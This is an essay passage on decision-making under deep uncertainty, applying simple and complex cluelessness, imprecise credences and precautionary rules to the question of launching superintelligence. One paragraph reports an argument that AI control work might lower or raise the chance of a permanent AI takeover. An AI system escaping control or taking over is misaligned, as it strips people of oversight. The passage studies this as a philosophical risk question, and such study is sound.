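The unforeseen effects will not simply cancel out either. If 10,000 independent effects are each equally likely to be worth +1 or −1, their total will differ from zero by about 80 on average, and that average difference grows with the number of effects. Greaves therefore accepts that nobody can be much more than 50% confident that helping the old lady will turn out better than walking past.

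But people don't need that confidence to make a good decision. Helping the old lady might lead to a murderous dictator in the 22nd century, but so might walking past her. If the two possibilities are equally likely, they cancel out when we compare the expected values of helping and walking past, leaving only the benefit to the old lady.

This reasoning relies on a principle of indifference, under which people give equal credence to possibilities when they have no more reason to believe one than another. Lenman rejects the principle because it gives contradictory answers when people divide the possibilities differently, the same problem that arose when kinds of future were given equal weights. Greaves replies that this is an objection only to using the principle everywhere. Doctors and statisticians rely on restricted versions of it when they interpret medical trials. Mason is less confident,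 arguing in *Consequentialism and the Principle of Indifference* (2004) that nobody can defend the principle independently but that all practical reasoning would collapse without it.

### Why the effects of AGI don't cancel

Greaves calls cases like the old lady's "simple" cluelessness. Cluelessness is "complex" when there are specific reasons to expect one option's long-term effects to be better, others to expect them to be worse, and no clear way to weigh the reasons against each other.

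Her example is a charity that distributes bednets against malaria. Saving a child's life also affects the size of the population, and there are serious arguments both that a larger population would be good and that it would be bad. These arguments may rest on different considerations, such as the benefits of having more people to solve problems and the pressure on resources, so a person who finds both sides inconclusive has no reason to give each conclusion a credence of exactly 50%.

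Some effects of launching superintelligence are of the simple kind. A launch would change which children are born next year, but it could just as easily prevent the birth of a tyrant as cause one, so those effects can be left out of the average. The effects that dominate the dispute are complex. Superintelligence could make engineered pathogens and wars more or less likely, and a good argument for one side does not imply an equally good one for the other.

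*The Cluelessness Objection Revisited* argues that the distinction between simple and complex cases fails, and that cluelessness is a worse problem than Greaves believes. If so, even the old lady's case is in doubt. The distinction matters less for AGI, because hardly anyone thinks the arguments for and against it are symmetrical.

### A range instead of a number

Philosophers call a range of probabilities an imprecise credence. Elga (2010) rejects imprecise credences in *Subjective Probabilities should be Sharp*, but gives an example that makes them attractive. A stranger on the street pulls a tube of toothpaste out of a bag, then a live jellyfish, then a travel-sized tube of toothpaste. The evidence hardly seems to require a credence of exactly 54% that the next object will be toothpaste. An answer like "between 10% and 80%" seems more honest.

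Now suppose that AGI is worth +1 if it goes well and −4 if it goes badly, compared with 0 for never building it. If p is the probability that it goes badly, the average effect is:

**(1 − p) × 1 − p × 4 = 1 − 5p**

The average is zero when the risk is 20%. If the evidence is consistent with any risk from 5% to 60%, the average could be anywhere from +0.75 to −2, so we can't tell whether it is positive or negative.

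An average whose sign is unknown is different from an average of zero. If launching and not launching were exactly equal, any small bonus would make launching better. But if launching brought an extra benefit of 0.1 however it turned out, the average could be anywhere from +0.85 to −1.9, so its sign would still be unknown.

People who hold a range need a rule for turning it into a decision, and the rules disagree.

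| Rule | Applied to the example | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Allow any option that is best on some probability in the range | Launching is best at 5%, not launching at 60% | Both allowed |
| Allow only an option that is best on every probability in the range | Neither option is | Neither allowed |
| Choose the option with the best worst case | −2 for launching, 0 for not launching | Don't launch |
| Average over the range, spread evenly | 32.5%, so 1 − 5 × 0.325 = −0.625 | Don't launch |

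Forbidding both options doesn't much help someone who has to take one of them. Greaves finds it more natural to say that it is indeterminate whether launching is permissible. She thinks this best explains why such decisions feel so uncomfortable, since a person has to act even though it is indeterminate what is permissible.

### Allowing either choice

A permissive rule lets people act on any probability the evidence doesn't rule out. If the evidence rules out neither 5% nor 60%, it seems wrong to criticise someone for acting on either. The rule still forbids any option that is worse than another on every probability in the range.

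Elga argues that it forbids too little. He imagines two bets on whether it will rain, offered one after the other. Bet A loses $10 if it rains and wins $15 if it doesn't. Bet B wins $15 if it rains and loses $10 if it doesn't. Anyone who accepts both is certain to gain $5. But Bet A is worth taking only if the chance of rain is below 60%, and Bet B only if it is above 40%. A person whose credence runs from 10% to 80% may therefore turn down both bets and miss out on a certain $5.

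A government could similarly refuse to launch AGI because the risk might be 60%, then refuse to pay for protection against a rival's AGI because the risk might be 5%.

One way out is to plan ahead, so that someone who rejects Bet A must then accept Bet B. Elga responds with the example of Sally, who cares only about money. Bet B has the same possible payoffs for her whether or not she has already turned down Bet A, and he can't see why a past bet should affect what she may do. He concludes that perfectly rational people always have sharp credences, meaning a single probability for each claim.

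Bradley and Steele (2014), in *Should subjective probabilities be sharp?*, reply that Elga assumes too much about rationality and that people with imprecise credences can make reasonable sequences of choices. Sally knows from the start that both bets are coming, and turning down both is a bad plan on every probability in her range. The real disagreement is about whether she has a reason to stick to a better plan halfway through, which is also a question for people with sharp credences who are tempted to break a promise.

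Even if Elga is right, his conclusion doesn't settle whether AGI does good on average. He allows that two rational people with the same evidence might hold different sharp credences. One could choose 10%, which makes the average +0.5, and the other 40%, which makes it −1. Each would then have a definite answer, but they would disagree about whether the average is positive or negative.

### Judging by the worst case

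The worst-case rule gives a definite answer and protects people from the most harmful mistake their evidence allows. It also handles the two bets correctly, and Elga admits in *Errata for Subjective probabilities should be sharp* (2012) that he was wrong to think otherwise. A person who follows the rule can see that accepting Bet A will lead them to accept Bet B as well, for a certain gain of $5, so they accept both.

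The rule can, however, make people pay to avoid learning something relevant. Suppose a ticket wins 3 if a fair coin landed heads and loses 1 if it landed tails, so it is worth 1 on average. An expert who knows how the coin landed and whether AGI would go badly offers to reveal whether the two match, meaning heads and badly or tails and well. If the expert reports a match, the chance of heads becomes the same as the chance that AGI goes badly, which is anywhere from 5% to 60%. In the worst case, 5%, the ticket is worth −0.8, so the person gives it up. If the expert reports no match, the person keeps it. Judged in advance by its worst case, listening is worth only 0.3, compared with 1 for keeping the ticket without listening, so the person would pay up to 0.7 to avoid hearing the report.

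The rule also considers only the worst end of the range. If the range were 0.1% to 21%, the average would run from +0.995 to −0.05, and the rule would still forbid the launch. A softer version gives some weight to both the best and worst cases. In the main example, it allows the launch if the worst case gets less than about 27% of the weight, but there is no obvious way to choose the weight.

### Averaging over the range

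Averaging uses the whole range and always gives an answer, but the 32.5% looks more precise than it is. The same range of risk can be written as "one in n", with n running from 1.67 to 20. If someone treats every value of n in that range as equally likely, the average risk is about 13.6% and the average effect of AGI is +0.32. Treating every percentage as equally likely expresses the same ignorance, but makes the average effect negative.

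Elga separately objects to using the midpoint of a range. Under that rule, someone whose credence in toothpaste ranges from 10% to 80% would have to value a ticket that pays $100 for toothpaste at exactly $45. Evidence too weak to support a probability of 45% is also too weak to support a price of $45. In the AGI example, a person who insists that nobody can put a number on the risk would behave just like someone who put it at 32.5%.

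### Does ignorance favour caution?

The precautionary principle comes from environmental policy. Under its mild form, a lack of scientific certainty is no excuse for delaying protection against serious harm. This is hard to dispute, but it doesn't determine how much that protection is worth or whether launching AGI is a mistake. Under its strict form, nobody may go ahead with an activity until they have shown it is safe, which would forbid a launch as long as the range of probability estimates includes a serious risk.

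The strict form can favour launching AGI when the alternative is also dangerous. Suppose the evidence can't rule out a 55% chance that humanity without AGI suffers a catastrophe worth −4. The worst case without AGI is then −2.2, compared with −2 for launching, so the worst-case rule favours the launch. People who apply precaution only to new technology assume that they understand the dangers of doing without it.

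If people average over the possible probabilities, ignorance alone doesn't favor or oppose AGI, and the result depends on the stakes. With no evidence, someone who spreads their credence evenly from 0% to 100% gets an average risk of 50%, which makes AGI worth −1.5. If success were worth +4 and failure −1, the same ignorance would make AGI worth +1.5. The worst-case rule, however, forbids a launch under total ignorance even if success would be worth a million and failure −1.

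The irreversibility of extinction is a better argument for caution. But this argument applies even when the odds are known, and not knowing them strengthens it only if waiting would narrow the range of plausible probabilities.

### Does ignorance undercut the pessimists?

Goertzel told Big Think that predicting superhuman AI is "almost like a Rorschach type of thing", referring to the test in which people describe what they see in inkblots. He said nobody knows what such a machine will do, so optimists focus on the good possibilities and worried people on the bad ones. He also complained that Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* makes disaster sound very likely when its arguments show only that nobody can rule it out.

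If that is a fair reading of the book, the complaint is a good reply to anyone who is nearly certain of doom. But someone who doesn't know the risk can't claim that it is low either. In the example, AGI does harm on average if the risk is above 20% and good if it is below, so someone who can't tell which side of 20% the risk is on can't draw either conclusion. Sienicki and Sienicki decline to estimate the probability of extinction, which is different from estimating it at zero.

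The remark about inkblots also applies to Goertzel, whose case for open development rests partly on what he called a "gut feel". He also observed that the first people to farm or to speak had no idea what would follow, and that language or civilisation could have led to everyone's death, and still could. Goertzel takes this as a description of how humanity has always lived, though a worried person could take it as a warning.

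If temperament shapes people's estimates, each person should trust their own estimate less and widen their range to include what someone of the opposite temperament would believe. The wider range is more likely to include both net good and net harm, which would leave the answer unsettled. Temperament can't be the whole explanation, though, because whether a particular training method is safe has a correct answer, unlike what an inkblot depicts.

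### How far does the problem spread?

DiGiovanni (2025) argues in *3. Why impartial altruists should suspend judgment under unawareness* that for nearly everything people do about the far future, it is unsettled whether the expected effect is good or bad. He holds that one strategy is better than another only if it has a higher expected value on every reasonable way of filling in the unknowns. He thinks almost no strategy meets this standard, because many important consequences haven't occurred to anyone. The consequences people have thought of may be a biased sample, since people notice possibilities that interest them or that make their own projects look good.

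He applies this to work on AI control, which aims to stop AI systems from doing serious damage even if their goals are bad. Such work might lower the chance that AI permanently takes over, but it might also make companies complacent. He puts the effect on that chance somewhere between a fall of 2 percentage points and a rise of 1. He admits that he made these numbers up, and says this is the point, since nobody has grounds for a narrower range.

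DiGiovanni quotes Greaves and MacAskill for the opposite view. They don't think any reasonable range includes a probability on which efforts to reduce AI risk save as few as 0.001 lives per $100. Both sides agree that credences can be imprecise, so they disagree about how wide the range should be. The ends of a range can be as hard to justify as a single number. In the main example, lowering the top of the range from 60% to 19% would change the sign of the expected value from undetermined to positive.

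DiGiovanni argues that each newly discovered danger is also evidence about what else people have missed, and that nobody knows how strong that evidence is. If so, people can't treat the unknowns as simple cluelessness, where unknown considerations are as likely to help as to harm and people can go by the ones they know. His opponents can answer that people should adjust their estimate if the evidence points in some direction, and otherwise act on their present estimate because it is still the best they have.

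Some choices remain clear even when it is unclear whether AGI would do more good than harm. Suppose that a launch will go ahead anyway, and that a safety measure would cut the risk, p, by a tenth of its level but reduce value by 0.02 in other ways. The measure's net gain is 0.5p − 0.02, which is +0.005 if the risk is 5% and +0.28 if it is 60%. It is worth taking at every probability in the range. If the measure might instead raise the risk by a tenth, as DiGiovanni fears with AI control, it becomes unclear whether the measure would do more good than harm.

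Greaves points out that people face complex cluelessness all the time, for instance when they choose a career or decide whether to have children, and that governments face it when they decide whether to go to war. Most people accept that they must sometimes choose without a decisive reason. When they can't weigh the long-term effects, they can still consider things such as honesty, the interests of people now alive, or whether those who would bear the risk have agreed to it.
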